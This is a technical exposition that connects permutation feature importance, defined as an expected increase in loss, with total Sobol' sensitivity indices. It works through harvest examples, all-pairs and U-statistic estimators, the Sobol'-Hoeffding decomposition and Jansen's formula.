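# Permutation feature importance as an expected increase in loss, and its relation to total sensitivity indices

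## Two ways of asking how much an input matters

Permutation feature importance and the total sensitivity index both measure how much one input contributes to a result that depends on many. Permutation importance comes from machine learning. An analyst shuffles one input's values among the cases in a dataset and records how much worse a model's predictions get. The total sensitivity index, also called the total Sobol' index after the mathematician Ilya Sobol', comes from the study of computer simulations. It is the amount by which the output still varies, on average, when all inputs except one are known. People use both measures to rank inputs and to find the ones they can safely ignore.

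Although permutation feature importance measures an increase in prediction error and the total sensitivity index measures variance, they differ only by a factor of two in one standard situation. In other situations, an input can score high on one and zero on the other.

### Inputs, outcome, and two functions

The inputs are X = (X_1, ..., X_p), the outcome is Y, and X_-j denotes all the inputs except X_j. For example, the inputs might describe how a farmer treats a plot of land, and Y might be the harvest.

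Inputs rarely settle the outcome. Two plots with the same treatment give different harvests. What the inputs do settle is an average, the regression function:

m(x) = E[Y | X = x]

The symbol E stands for an average over the population that the data come from, and the vertical bar means "given". So m(x) is a conditional expectation, the average outcome among all cases whose inputs equal x. The remainder, Y − m(X), is the noise, which by construction averages to zero at every x, though its spread may vary with x.

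The analyst does not know m, so they estimate it by fitting a model f to a finite set of cases. This model could be a straight line, a neural network or a collection of decision trees, and it may differ from m. The distinction matters because permutation importance describes f, while the total index describes m.

We measure how well f predicts with a loss function L(y, ŷ), the penalty for predicting ŷ when the true value is y. Leo Breiman (2001) gives the two usual choices in the glossary to *Statistical Modeling*. For numerical outcomes, the loss is the squared error (y − ŷ)²; for categories, it is 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one. The expected loss E[L(Y, f(X))] is the average penalty on new cases from the same population. Machine-learning researchers call this the generalisation error and estimate it on data not used to fit f.

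Under squared loss the expected loss splits in two:

E[(Y − f(X))²] = E[(Y − m(X))²] + E[(m(X) − f(X))²]

To see why m is the best predictor under squared loss, we can write Y − f(X) as (Y − m(X)) + (m(X) − f(X)), square it and take the average. The cross term vanishes because, at any fixed x, the second bracket is constant and the first averages to zero. The expected loss is therefore a noise term that does not depend on f, plus the mean squared difference between f and m, which is zero when f equals m.

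### What knowing an input does to the variance

The variance of Y, E[(Y − E[Y])²], is also the expected squared loss from always predicting the overall mean without knowing any of the inputs. A conditional variance, such as Var(Y | X_2 = 1), is the same calculation restricted to cases that share a value of X_2.

Suppose a farmer irrigates half of the plots (X_1 = 1) and independently fertilises half of the plots (X_2 = 1), so all four combinations are equally common. The table gives the expected harvest m in tonnes.

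| | No fertiliser (X_2 = 0) | Fertiliser (X_2 = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Dry (X_1 = 0) | 2 | 4 |
| Irrigated (X_1 = 1) | 6 | 12 |
| Mean of the column | 4 | 8 |
| Variance within the column | 4 | 16 |

The four harvests average 6, and their squared distances from 6 are 16, 4, 0 and 36, so the variance of m is 14. Now take someone who knows only whether a plot got fertiliser. The best available guess for m is the column mean, 4 or 8, and the average squared miss is 4 in one column and 16 in the other, or 10 overall. Knowledge of the fertiliser has removed the rest: the two column means vary around 6 with a variance of 4, and 10 + 4 = 14. This is the law of total variance:

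Var(m(X)) = E[Var(m(X) | X_2)] + Var(E[m(X) | X_2])

The law holds for any outcome and any set of known inputs, even if the inputs depend on one another. Cho and Joseph (2026), in *Measuring Variable Importance Using Proportional Inclusive Marginal Effects*, interpret both terms as measures of prediction. The first is the smallest expected squared error that any function of the known inputs can reach. The second is the reduction in that error compared with always predicting the overall mean.

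The same calculation works along the rows. Someone who knows the irrigation but not the fertiliser guesses 3 or 9 and is left with an average variance of 5. The average leftover variance is therefore 10 when only irrigation is unknown and 5 when only fertiliser is unknown, and these are the total indices of irrigation and fertiliser.

Real harvests also have noise, so suppose a coin flip adds or subtracts one tonne on each plot. The noise variance is 1 everywhere, so Var(Y) = 14 + 1 = 15, and even predicting with m itself gives an expected loss of 1. Now suppose a fitted model f adds up a separate effect for each treatment and predicts 1, 5, 7 and 11 tonnes where m is 2, 4, 6 and 12. It is off by one tonne in every cell, which raises its expected loss to 2. That is small compared with the total variance of 15, so the model predicts well, but it is wrong about what fertiliser does. Under f,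 fertiliser adds 4 tonnes on every plot, when it actually adds 2 on dry land and 6 on irrigated land.

### Shuffling a column

Permutation importance began as a way to help interpret random forests, a method Breiman presented in *Random Forests* in 2001. A random forest grows many decision trees, each on its own random sample of the data, and combines their votes into one prediction. Forests predict well, but nobody can read a thousand trees, and Breiman called forests "impenetrable" to simple interpretation.

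After each tree in the forest is built, the program takes the cases left out of that tree's sample, randomly permutes the values of one variable among them, and runs them down the tree. When all the trees are done, it compares the forest's votes on these permuted cases with the true classes and reports the percentage increase in the misclassification rate. Permuting a variable keeps the same values in the same proportions but breaks their connection to the outcome and, less obviously, to the other variables.

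One of Breiman's examples predicted the party of 435 members of the US Congress from their records on 16 votes. Shuffling the fourth vote tripled the error rate. A forest that used only that vote had an error of 4.3%, about the same as a forest that used all 16, so in this case the variable with the high score contained nearly all the predictive information in the votes.

On a diabetes data set, shuffling ranked variable 2 as by far the most important, followed by variables 8 and 6. The error was 29.7% with variable 2 alone and 23.1% with all the variables. Adding variable 6 to variable 2 reduced the error to 26.4%, but adding variable 8 instead reduced it only to 29.4%. Breiman attributed this to variable 8 carrying some of the same information as variable 2. So the first paper already showed a gap between how much a model's error rises when a column is shuffled and how much the column adds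 to what the others supply.

A third example, from *Statistical Modeling*, shows that permutation scores reflect what the model f has failed to learn. The data covered 155 hepatitis patients and 19 variables, with survival as the outcome. A forest had an error of 12.3%, and shuffling singled out variables 12 and 17. Breiman then shuffled the same variables in a logistic regression, a standard statistical model for yes-or-no outcomes, and neither made the top three. Only the fitted model had changed. The logistic regression was weak, with an error of 17.4%, not much better than the 20.6% that comes from predicting that every patient survives.

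### Sharing out the variance of a simulation

The other tradition, sensitivity analysis, developed around models that people write down instead of fitting to data, such as simulations of chemical reactions, rivers or buried nuclear waste. It studies how the uncertainty in a model's output divides among its uncertain inputs. *An annotated timeline of sensitivity analysis* (Tarantola, Ferretti and colleagues, 2024) traces the field back to a 1905 index by Karl Pearson for non-linear relations between two variables, and to Ronald Fisher's work on the design of experiments in the 1920s and 1930s. The decisive change came in the 1980s, when cheaper computing let researchers draw random values for all the inputs within specified ranges and run the simulation on each draw.

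*On sensitivity estimation for nonlinear mathematical models* (Sobol', 1990; in English, 1993) gives a theorem that breaks a function of many inputs into a sum of pieces, with one for each input, one for each pair of inputs, and so on. The variances of the pieces add up to the variance of the whole function, so each piece has a share of the total. In *Global sensitivity indices for nonlinear mathematical models and their Monte Carlo estimates*, Sobol' (2001) considered these shares "more or less evident". Sobol' saw the breakthrough as the algorithm, which estimates the shares by running the model at random points, without needing its formula.

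Sobol' also explained why the pieces that belong to one input alone are not enough. In a model where two inputs are the amounts of two chemical elements, each element may have a tiny share by itself while the pair has a large one, because the output depends mainly on a compound that contains both. Scoring each input only by its own piece would make both seem unimportant. Homma and Saltelli (1996), in *Importance measures in global sensitivity analysis of nonlinear models*, addressed this with the "total effect" index, which credits an input with its own piece and every piece it shares with others. The total index share is the sum of these pieces divided by the output variance.

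The analyst chooses the probability distribution of the inputs. Sobol' let each input range from 0 to 1 and mentioned randomness only to explain the word "variance". His integrals would be variances if the inputs were a uniformly random point in that box. The survey *Interpretable and Explainable Surrogate Modeling for Simulations* (2026) describes how engineers still apply the indices to design parameters that are not random, typically by treating them as uniform across the range of possible designs.

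A deterministic simulator returns the same output for the same inputs, so there is no noise. The analyst can run the function itself, so f and m are identical. The analyst also chooses the input distributions and can easily make the inputs independent.

### Two literatures that rarely met

Most data sets don't offer these advantages. With observational data, as Cho and Joseph point out, the analyst knows neither the function nor the input distribution, the output is noisy, and the inputs are likely to be correlated. Patients' blood test results are correlated, for example, and so are politicians' votes.

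Bénard, Da Veiga and Scornet (2021), in *MDA for random forests*, think writers on variable importance seldom mentioned sensitivity analysis because, until quite recently, it concentrated on independent inputs. Independence is generally an unreasonable assumption in machine learning. This is surely a large part of the explanation, but it can't be all of it. Scholbeck, Moosbauer and colleagues (2023), in *Position Paper*, list tools that machine-learning researchers rebuilt or renamed without much awareness of their history, including the decomposition that Sobol' used, which goes back to work by Wassily Hoeffding in 1948. If independence had been the only obstacle, one would expect these researchers to have known the tools and set them aside. Scholbeck and colleagues also give another reason: research on sensitivity analysis is scattered across hydrology, engineering, economics and other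 fields, where outsiders are unlikely to come across it. Wei, Lu and Song (2015), in *Variable importance analysis*, had already found that many disciplines developed importance measures independently of one another.

The first link between the two measures dates from 2015. Bénard and colleagues credit Baptiste Gregorutti with showing that, for independent inputs, the quantity behind Breiman's shuffling is the total index, apart from the factor of two. Such links have since become more common. *Interpretable and Explainable Surrogate Modeling for Simulations* lists permutation importance as a sensitivity measure borrowed from machine learning. *A Principled Approach for Defining and Comparing Variable Importance Measures* (2025) extends the total index from variance to general loss functions, and Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted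 Permutations*, define both measures in the same notation.

A shared notation also makes the disagreements easier to see. Cho and Joseph consider an outcome that is the sum of two inputs, Y = X_1 + X_2. If the inputs are perfectly correlated, the total index of each is zero, because anyone who knows one already knows the other. But if a fitted model adds the two columns, shuffling one of them makes its predictions much worse, so the permutation importance of that input is large. Both numbers are correct, but an analyst who read the total index as "the importance" of X_1 would conclude that X_1 doesn't matter, while one who read the permutation importance that way would conclude that it does. When do the two measures agree, and what can an analyst learn from each when they don't?

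## Permutation importance as an expected increase in loss

Breiman's shuffling is a recipe for a particular data set. To compare it with a variance, we need the number that the recipe estimates, which depends on the model and on the population the data come from. For a model f and a loss function L, that number is

PI_j(f) = E[L(Y, f(X_j', X_-j))] − E[L(Y, f(X))]

The second term is the ordinary expected loss. The first is the expected loss when X_j' replaces X_j and all the other inputs keep their true values. Here X_j' is an independent copy of X_j, meaning a draw from the distribution of X_j that is independent of the outcome and of all the inputs. PI_j(f) is therefore the average extra loss from predicting with a value of X_j that belongs to another, randomly chosen case.

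### What the independent copy keeps and what it breaks

The copy has the same distribution as the original input, as a shuffled column does. Substituting it does not change the joint distribution of Y and X_-j, so the other inputs carry as much information about the outcome as before.

Permuting an input breaks its link to Y. It also breaks the input's links to the other inputs, as Gregorutti, Michel and Saint-Pierre (2013) point out in *Correlation and variable importance in random forests*. For example, permuting the heights in a table of heights and weights gives each person a height that is unrelated to their outcome or their weight.

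The replacement value is independent of Y because it is drawn from an unrelated case. Merrick, in *Randomized Ablation Feature Importance*, argues that it is independent because it follows the distribution of X_j. But X_j itself follows that distribution and may predict Y very well, so having the same distribution does not guarantee independence.

In the harvest example, the fitted model f predicts 1 tonne for an untreated plot and adds 6 for irrigation and 4 for fertiliser, and its expected loss is 2. Suppose we replace the fertiliser entry with an independent copy. Half of the time the copy equals the true entry, and the expected loss stays at 2. Otherwise the prediction moves by 4 tonnes and ends up 3 tonnes from m on dry plots and 5 tonnes from m on irrigated ones. The squared distances, 9 and 25, average 17, and the noise adds 1, so the expected loss in these cases is 18. The overall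 expected loss is the average of 2 and 18, which is 10, so the permutation importance of fertiliser for f is 10 − 2 = 8.

An analyst who had m itself would get a different answer. The ordinary loss would be 1. A wrong fertiliser entry would move the prediction by 2 tonnes on dry land and 6 on irrigated land, so the expected loss would be 20 + 1 = 21 when the entry is wrong and 11 overall. The importance of fertiliser for m is therefore 11 − 1 = 10.

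### Model reliance

Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2018), in *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, define the same quantity using pairs of cases. They draw two cases, a and b, independently from the population and predict b's outcome from a's value of X_j and b's other inputs. The expected loss of these predictions, called the switched loss, equals the first term of PI_j(f), because a's value of X_j is independent of b and has the same distribution as b's value. They define "model reliance" as the ratio of the switched loss to the original loss, and give the difference, which is PI_j(f), as an alternative.

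Fertiliser has a ratio of 10/2 = 5 for the fitted model and 11/1 = 11 for m. A ratio of 1 means that scrambling the input doesn't change the loss. Fisher and colleagues prefer the ratio because, unlike the difference, it doesn't depend on the units of Y. Dong and Rudin (2020) show in *Variable Importance Clouds* that, for linear models, multiplying Y by t multiplies the difference by t². Someone who weighed the harvest in kilograms instead of tonnes would report an importance of 8 million instead of 8. Dividing the difference by the variance of Y makes it independent of the units.

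The ratio has its own drawback in that it depends on the noise. Suppose the coin flip added or subtracted 2 tonnes instead of 1, making the noise variance 4. Both losses of m would rise by 3, to 4 and 14. The difference would still be 10, but the ratio would fall from 11 to 3.5, even though the effect of fertiliser had not changed. With no noise, the denominator of the ratio for m would be zero. Fisher and colleagues acknowledge that the difference is more stable when the original loss is small, and that its sampling distribution is easier to work out. The difference is the right choice for a comparison with a variance.

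The same definition works for a group of inputs scrambled together. Fisher and colleagues fitted a model to the risk scores for violent reoffending that COMPAS, a proprietary tool used in US courts, gave defendants in Broward County, Florida. On 2,873 defendants held out from the fit, scrambling race and sex together raised the model's loss by 9% (a ratio of 1.09). Scrambling age, number of prior offences and whether the charge was a felony together raised it by 178% (a ratio of 2.78).

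The ratio can also be below 1, or the difference negative, for example when a model's prediction rises with an input that actually lowers the outcome. Replacing the input's true value with a random one then reduces the expected loss. Fisher and colleagues show that under fairly mild conditions such a model is a poor choice, because the same class contains another model that doesn't rely on the input and predicts at least as well.

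### The fitted model or the regression function

Here f can be any fixed function, such as a forest, an invented formula or a competitor's product. Many statisticians define the quantity more narrowly. Gregorutti and colleagues, who credit the formal definition to Zhu and colleagues, define it only for the regression function m. Ramosaj and Pauly (2019) do the same in *Asymptotic Unbiasedness of the Permutation Importance Measure in Random Forest Models*. *Aggregate Models, Not Explanations* (2026) defines it at the optimal model.

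The disagreement is about what an analyst wants to learn. *A Principled Approach for Defining and Comparing Variable Importance Measures* argues that a fitted model is only a surrogate for the process that generated the data. On this view, the definition of importance should not mention the fitted model, and the model's errors are part of the estimation problem. That makes sense for a biologist who uses a random forest only to learn which genes matter, but much less sense for a defendant, whose risk score comes from one specific model whether or not that model is accurate.

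Under the narrower definition, the quantity defined can also differ from the one that shuffling estimates. Gregorutti and colleagues note that their population quantity depends only on the distribution of the data, while the value obtained by shuffling depends strongly on the algorithm that produced the model. Including f in the notation PI_j(f) avoids this confusion. Shuffling estimates PI_j(f) for the model at hand, which may or may not be close to PI_j(m). In the harvest example, the two values were 8 and 10.

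### From the population to four rows

Suppose a model predicts a plot's harvest in tonnes by adding the plot's soil score to the number of sacks of fertiliser. An analyst has data on four plots that were not used to build the model.

| Plot | Sacks | Soil score | Harvest | Prediction | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| B | 1 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 1 |
| C | 2 | 1 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
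| D | 3 | 3 | 5 | 6 | 1 |

The average squared error, 1, estimates the original loss. For the switched loss, the analyst needs predictions that combine one plot's soil score with another plot's sacks. There are 16 combinations, with these squared errors:

| | Sacks from A (0) | From B (1) | From C (2) | From D (3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plot A | 1 | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| Plot B | 0 | 1 | 4 | 9 |
| Plot C | 9 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
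| Plot D | 4 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Breiman's method uses one random permutation, which picks one entry from each row and each column. The result depends heavily on which permutation is drawn. If the shuffle swaps A's sacks with B's and C's with D's, all four errors are 0, and the estimated importance is 0 − 1 = −1. If it swaps A with C and B with D, the errors are 1, 9, 9 and 1, and the estimate is 5 − 1 = 4. These are the lowest and highest estimates that any permutation of these four rows can give.

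Fisher and colleagues remove the randomness by using every pair of different rows. With n rows there are n(n − 1) such pairs, here 12, which correspond to the cells off the table's diagonal. Their errors add up to 36, so the estimated switched loss is 36/12 = 3, the difference is 2 and the ratio is 3.

The all-pairs estimate takes a lot of computation for large data sets, since 1,000 rows require 999,000 predictions. Fisher and colleagues therefore offer an estimator that needs only one prediction per row. It splits the sample in half and swaps the values of X_j between the halves, matching the first row of one half with the first row of the other, and so on. With A and B in one half and C and D in the other, this is the swap that gave 4. Averaging the half-sample estimates over every possible ordering of the rows gives the all-pairs estimate, so the all-pairs estimate is never noisier than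 the estimate from a single swap.

### Why a row must not be paired with itself

The diagonal of the table pairs each row with its own value of X_j, so the expected loss there is the original loss, not the switched loss. For two different rows, the value of X_j from one row is independent of everything in the other, so the expected loss of the pairing is the switched loss. An average of such terms has the same expectation, even when the pairs overlap, so the all-pairs and half-sample estimators are unbiased. The only assumption about f is that it was fixed before anyone looked at these rows. The ratio of two unbiased estimates is not unbiased in general, which is another small reason to prefer the difference.

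A random permutation leaves one row in its place on average. With four rows, 15 of the 24 permutations leave at least one row in place. Averaged over all 24, the switched loss in the example is 40/16 = 2.5 and the importance is 1.5, whereas using all pairs of different rows gives an importance of 2. Fumagalli, Muschalik and colleagues (2022), in *Incremental Permutation Feature Importance (iPFI)*, prove that multiplying the average importance over permutations by n/(n − 1) always gives the all-pairs estimate, which here is 1.5 × 4/3 = 2. Using only permutations that move every row also removes the bias.

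Ramosaj and Pauly restrict their proofs to permutations that move every row and warn users to check whether their software does the same. For a fixed model, letting some rows stay in place makes little difference with enough data. The resulting bias is 25% with four rows but only 0.1% with 1,000. It could matter for a random forest that evaluates each tree on only a few left-out cases.

In *FORTE*, which describes the system Pinterest uses to find inputs it can drop from its recommendation models, Arun, Ren and colleagues (2026) call a single random permutation "already unbiased". They mean that it is unbiased for the average over all the permutations their system allows on one fixed data set. In the four-row example, with squared error in place of their ranking metric, that average would be 1.5. A single shuffle is unbiased for this target but slightly biased for the population value. Merrick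 also distinguishes between a population version and a "fixed-data" version of the measure.

The two targets also explain some conflicting advice about repeats. *xplainfi* (2026), which describes a package for the statistical language R, recommends averaging over several permutations to stabilise the score. Arun and colleagues would rather use the same computing time on more rows. Repeats reduce the random variation from shuffling, but not the variation from which cases ended up in the data. They are well worth having with four plots, but probably not with as much data as Pinterest has.

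### What U-statistics supply

The all-pairs estimate is a U-statistic. *Microscopic Probabilities for U-Statistics and Almost-Balanced Permutations* (2026) describes a U-statistic as a function of k rows, unaffected by their order, averaged over every set of k rows in the data. Here k is 2, and the function returns the change in the pair's average loss when the two rows swap their values of X_j.

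The theory of such averages goes back to the same work by Hoeffding as the decomposition that Sobol' used. The pairs overlap, so the 12 numbers in the example are far from 12 independent observations. But a U-statistic's deviation from its expectation splits into an ordinary average, with one independent contribution from each row, and a remainder that shrinks faster as n grows. The estimate is therefore approximately normal in large samples, and its variance falls in proportion to 1/n. (If f ignores X_j, the contributions are all zero, but then so is every estimate.)

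There are also guarantees for finite samples. When every loss lies between 0 and B, Hoeffding's inequality, as Fisher and colleagues apply it, bounds the chance that the estimated switched loss misses the true one by more than t:

probability of a larger miss ≤ 2 exp(−n t² / B²)

For a classifier with a loss of 0 or 1 and 1,000 rows, the estimated error rate after switching is within 0.061 of the true one with a probability of at least 95%. That margin is wide for an input whose importance is 0.02, but the bound covers the worst case, and a normal approximation will usually give a narrower interval. Merrick proposes a simple interval, which is the mean change in loss across rows plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. With repeated shuffles, Merrick's formula for the population version counts each repeat of a row as a new observation. This understates the uncertainty, because the interval would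 shrink towards zero width as the number of repeats grew, even with only four plots.

All these results treat f as given. If an analyst fits f to the same rows, the original loss will usually look too small, which is why Breiman scored each tree on cases it had not used. Fisher and colleagues prove a bound that holds for all the models in a sufficiently restricted class at once, so separate data are not always strictly necessary. Even with separate data, an interval for PI_j(f) covers only this one model. *Imputation Uncertainty in Interpretable Machine Learning Methods* (2025) distinguishes it from the average importance over all the models that the same algorithm might have produced from other samples, which has an additional source of variance. (Model class reliance, the range of importance among models that predict about equally well, is a different matter again.)

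Random forests don't fit the theory directly, since each tree depends on the data. In *A Central Limit Theorem for the Permutation Importance Measure*, Föge, Schmid and colleagues (2024) first replace every tree with m. This turns the forest's importance score into a generalised U-statistic, which they show is approximately normal. They then prove that the difference between the trees and m becomes negligible. The proof requires many assumptions, including independent inputs, an additive m, bounded noise and a random number of trees.

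### The increase under squared loss

With squared loss, the increase splits into two parts that are easier to interpret. Write D for the amount by which the replacement changes the prediction:

D = f(X) − f(X_j', X_-j)

The error after the replacement is the old error plus this change, Y − f(X_j', X_-j) = (Y − f(X)) + D. Squaring both sides, taking expectations and subtracting the original loss leaves

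PI_j(f) = E[D²] + 2E[(Y − f(X)) D]

Now hold X and X_j' fixed. Then D is a constant, and so is f(X). The only thing that still varies is Y, and its average is m(X), because X_j' carries no information about the outcome. So m(X) can take the place of Y:

PI_j(f) = E[(f(X) − f(X_j', X_-j))²] + 2E[(m(X) − f(X)) (f(X) − f(X_j', X_-j))]

The first part is the mean squared change in the predictions. It is never negative, and an analyst can estimate it without observed outcomes. The second part is a cross term between the model's errors and the changes in its predictions. If f equals m, the cross term is zero and the importance equals the first part. A nonzero cross term can raise or lower the importance.

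For the fitted harvest model, the predictions move by 4 tonnes half of the time, so the first part is 16/2 = 8, which is the whole importance. The cross term is zero even though f is wrong in every cell, because the products of error and movement, −4 on dry plots and +4 on irrigated ones, cancel. They don't cancel in the four-row example. Over its 12 pairs, the mean squared movement of the predictions is 3.33, and the cross term, with the observed harvests used in place of m, is −1.33. These sum to 2, as before. With so few rows, noise alone could produce a cross term of that size.

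When f = m, the cross term vanishes even if Y is noisy. Borgonovo and colleagues reduce permutation importance to the movement of the predictions "if the model is a perfect predictor", which sounds as if the model must predict every outcome exactly. Ramosaj and Pauly allow for noise and obtain the same result for m, but they assume that the inputs are pairwise independent and that the noise is independent of them. The derivation above needs none of these assumptions. As long as the expectations are finite, the noise may be large, its spread may vary with x, and the inputs may depend on one another.

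For a linear model with coefficients β, both parts have simple formulas. The prediction moves by β_j(X_j − X_j'), so the first part is 2β_j² Var(X_j). The cross term is 2β_j times the covariance between X_j and the model's error Y − f(X). Adding them up gives the formula that Dong and Rudin derive:

PI_j(f) = 2β_j Cov(Y, X_j) − 2β_j Σ_{k≠j} β_k Cov(X_k, X_j)

If β holds the coefficients of the best linear fit in the population, with an intercept, the fit's errors are uncorrelated with every input. The cross term then vanishes again, even if the true m is nonlinear, and the importance of input j is 2β_j² Var(X_j).

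## The total sensitivity index

The total sensitivity index depends only on the regression function m and the distribution of the inputs:

T_j = E[Var(m(X) | X_-j)]

The inner part, Var(m(X) | X_-j), is the variance of m(X) that remains when every input except X_j is known. It can depend on the values of those other inputs, so the outer expectation averages it over the population. In the harvest example, the remaining variance for fertiliser is 1 on dry plots and 9 on irrigated ones, which average to the total index of 5 found earlier. The total index for irrigation was 10.

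These numbers are in squared tonnes. Dividing by the variance of the outcome gives the total index share, T_j / Var(Y), which has no units. With the one-tonne coin flip, Var(Y) is 15, so the shares are 1/3 for fertiliser and 2/3 for irrigation. People who work with deterministic simulators usually divide by Var(m(X)), which equals Var(Y) when there is no noise. With noisy data, Var(m(X)) is smaller. Here it is 14, and dividing by it would raise fertiliser's share from 33% to 36%.

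### Splitting m into pieces

If the inputs are independent, T_j is also a sum of variances, one for each way in which input j affects m. To see this we need the Sobol'-Hoeffding decomposition, which splits m into pieces. It starts with the overall mean, m_0 = E[m(X)]. Next comes one piece for each input, the main effect, which is the average of m at each value of that input, minus the overall mean:

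m_j(x_j) = E[m(X) | X_j = x_j] − m_0

Each pair of inputs then gets an interaction, which is whatever the two do together beyond their separate main effects:

m_jk(x_j, x_k) = E[m(X) | X_j = x_j, X_k = x_k] − m_j(x_j) − m_k(x_k) − m_0

Triples and larger groups follow the same pattern. We average m with the group's values fixed, then subtract every piece that belongs to a smaller group inside it. The last piece, for all p inputs at once, contains whatever is left, so the pieces always add up to m. Apart from the mean there are 2^p − 1 of them, or 1,023 for ten inputs. The harvest has only three:

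| Plot | m | Mean | Irrigation | Fertiliser | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dry, no fertiliser | 2 | 6 | −3 | −2 | +1 |
| Dry, fertiliser | 4 | 6 | −3 | +2 | −1 |
| Irrigated, no fertiliser | 6 | 6 | +3 | −2 | −1 |
| Irrigated, fertiliser | 12 | 6 | +3 | +2 | +1 |
| Variance | 14 | 0 | 9 | 4 | 1 |

The variances of the pieces add up to 14, the variance of m. This relies on the inputs being independent, which makes each piece average to zero over any one of its own inputs while the others stay fixed. For example, when we average the interaction m_jk over X_k with x_j fixed, its first term becomes E[m(X) | X_j = x_j], because X_k has the same distribution whatever x_j is. This equals m_j(x_j) + m_0, so it cancels the m_j and m_0 terms. The remaining term, m_k, averages to zero by construction. The same argument works for larger groups.

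Any two different pieces are therefore uncorrelated. At least one of them contains an input that the other lacks, and averaging their product over that input gives zero. As Francom and Nachtsheim (2025) explain in *A Review and Comparison of Different Sensitivity Analysis Techniques in Practice*, squaring both sides of the decomposition and taking expectations then eliminates the cross products and leaves only variances:

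Var(m(X)) = Σ_j Var(m_j) + Σ_{j<k} Var(m_jk) + ... + Var(m_{1...p})

Someone who knows every input except X_j can calculate all the pieces that do not contain X_j. The pieces that do contain it average to zero over X_j, so the best guess leaves them out, and its error is their sum. T_j is the mean square of this error, so it equals the sum of the variances of those pieces. For fertiliser that is 4 + 1 = 5, as before.

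The first-order index, Var(E[m(X) | X_j]), is the variance of X_j's main effect. It is the average reduction in the variance of m(X) from learning X_j alone. For fertiliser it is 4. *Analysis of variance designs for model output* (Jansen, 1999) calls the first-order index the main-effect variance and the total index the all-effects variance. With independent inputs, the first-order index can't exceed the total index, and the difference between them comes entirely from interactions.

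The gap can be large for some inputs and small for others. Francom and Nachtsheim analysed a formula with ten uncertain parameters for the stress in a material under strain. One parameter alone explained about 70% of the variance. Another alone explained about 10%, but its interaction with the first explained a further 6%, so its total index was at least 16%.

The idea is older than Hoeffding's work. *Variance components and generalized Sobol' indices* (2012) traces it to Fisher and Mackenzie, who in 1923 divided the variance of a quantity measured on a finite grid of factors, much like the harvest table. Hoeffding extended it to functions of continuous inputs, and Sobol' reached it in a different way in 1969, while working on numerical integration.

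### Why the total shares can add up to more than one

Suppose m = X_1 + X_2 + X_1X_2, where the two inputs are independent and each has mean 0 and variance 1. The overall mean is 0. Given X_1 = x_1, the average of m is x_1, because both terms containing X_2 average to zero. So the main effects are X_1 and X_2, and the interaction is X_1X_2. Each has variance 1 (for the interaction, E[X_1²X_2²] = 1 × 1), and Var(m) = 3.

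The first-order index of X_1 is therefore 1, and T_1 = 1 + 1 = 2. We can check this from the definition. Given X_2, m = X_2 + (1 + X_2)X_1 has variance (1 + X_2)², and the average of this variance over X_2 is 1 + 0 + 1 = 2.

By symmetry, T_2 is also 2. If there is no noise, each input has a total index share of 2/3, and the shares add up to 4/3. The sum exceeds 1 by a third because the interaction's share, which is 1/3, counts towards both X_1 and X_2. In general, a piece that involves k inputs counts k times in the sum of the total indices. *Efficient estimation of the ANOVA mean dimension* (2020) credits Liu and Owen with this identity. Dividing the sum by Var(m) gives the mean dimension of the function, which is the average number of inputs per piece, weighted by variance, and equals 1 for an additive function.

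Noise lowers the sum of the shares. If Y had noise with a variance of 3, each share would fall to 1/3, and their sum would be 2/3 despite the interaction. So the inputs may interact even when the sum is below one.

Francom and Nachtsheim think that total indices lose interpretability because they count interactions more than once. They point to Shapley values as an alternative. This method from game theory divides each interaction equally among the inputs involved, so the values add up to the total variance. Here each input would get 1.5. That is a reasonable way to divide the variance, but the variance that remains when only one input is unknown is 2, because someone who doesn't know X_1 can't calculate any of the interaction. Total indices describe separate situations, each with a different unknown input, so there is no reason for them to add up to the variance.

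### Jansen's formula

The definition of T_j looks awkward to compute, since it seems to need a separate variance at every setting of the other inputs. Jansen's formula needs only pairs of values:

T_j = ½ E[(m(X) − m(X_j', X_-j))²]

Here X_j' is a redrawn value of input j. The proof depends on a simple fact about any quantity U with a finite variance. If U' is a second, independent draw from the same distribution, then U − U' has mean zero, and its variance is Var(U) + Var(U'). So

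E[(U − U')²] = 2 Var(U)

When all the inputs except X_j are held fixed, the values of m at the original X_j and at the redrawn X_j are independent draws from the same distribution, so their expected squared difference is 2 Var(m(X) | X_-j). Averaging this over the other inputs and halving gives T_j.

In the example with the product term, redrawing X_1 changes m by (X_1 − X_1')(1 + X_2). Each factor has a mean square of 2, so the expected squared change is 4, and half of that is 2. In the harvest example, the expected squared change from redrawing the fertiliser entry is 10, and half of that is 5.

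The redrawn value must be a conditional copy of X_j, which is a fresh draw from the distribution of X_j given the other inputs, made without using the outcome. If the inputs are independent, an independent copy is enough.

With a simulator, an analyst can draw N rows of inputs, run the simulation on each, redraw one input in every row, run it again, and average half the squared difference between the two outputs. Doing this for all p inputs takes N(p + 1) runs. Jansen also describes a "winding stairs" design, which redraws the inputs one at a time in rotation and compares each run with the one before. Most runs are then used in two comparisons, so N rounds take only about Np runs, but neighbouring comparisons are no longer independent.

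The estimate is an average of squares, so it is never negative. If m ignores X_j, every difference is zero, so the estimate is exactly zero for any number of runs. *Estimation and model errors in Gaussian-process-based Sensitivity Analysis of functional outputs* (2025) recommends the estimator for these two reasons and because it is asymptotically efficient, meaning that its variance in large samples is as small as possible. Other formulas lack these guarantees. Homma and Saltelli's, for example, subtracts an average of products from the variance, so sampling error can make the estimate negative.

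Puy, Becker and colleagues (2022), in *A comprehensive comparison of total-order estimators for global sensitivity analysis*, tested how much the choice of estimator matters. Earlier comparisons had usually relied on a few standard test functions, so their results might have depended on which functions were chosen. Puy and colleagues instead generated functions at random, with 3 to 100 inputs, and also varied the input distributions, the sampling method and the number of runs. They compared eight estimators over thousands of these settings. Jansen's was among the four best at ranking the inputs, with a median correlation of about 0.9 between the estimated and true rankings. The other four, including Homma and Saltelli's, had medians of about 0.35 or lower and sometimes reversed the true ranking. Jansen's was also among the three that came closest to the true values. This is a harder test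 than ranking, and an estimator by Razavi and Gupta that ranked inputs just as well often gave values far from the true ones.

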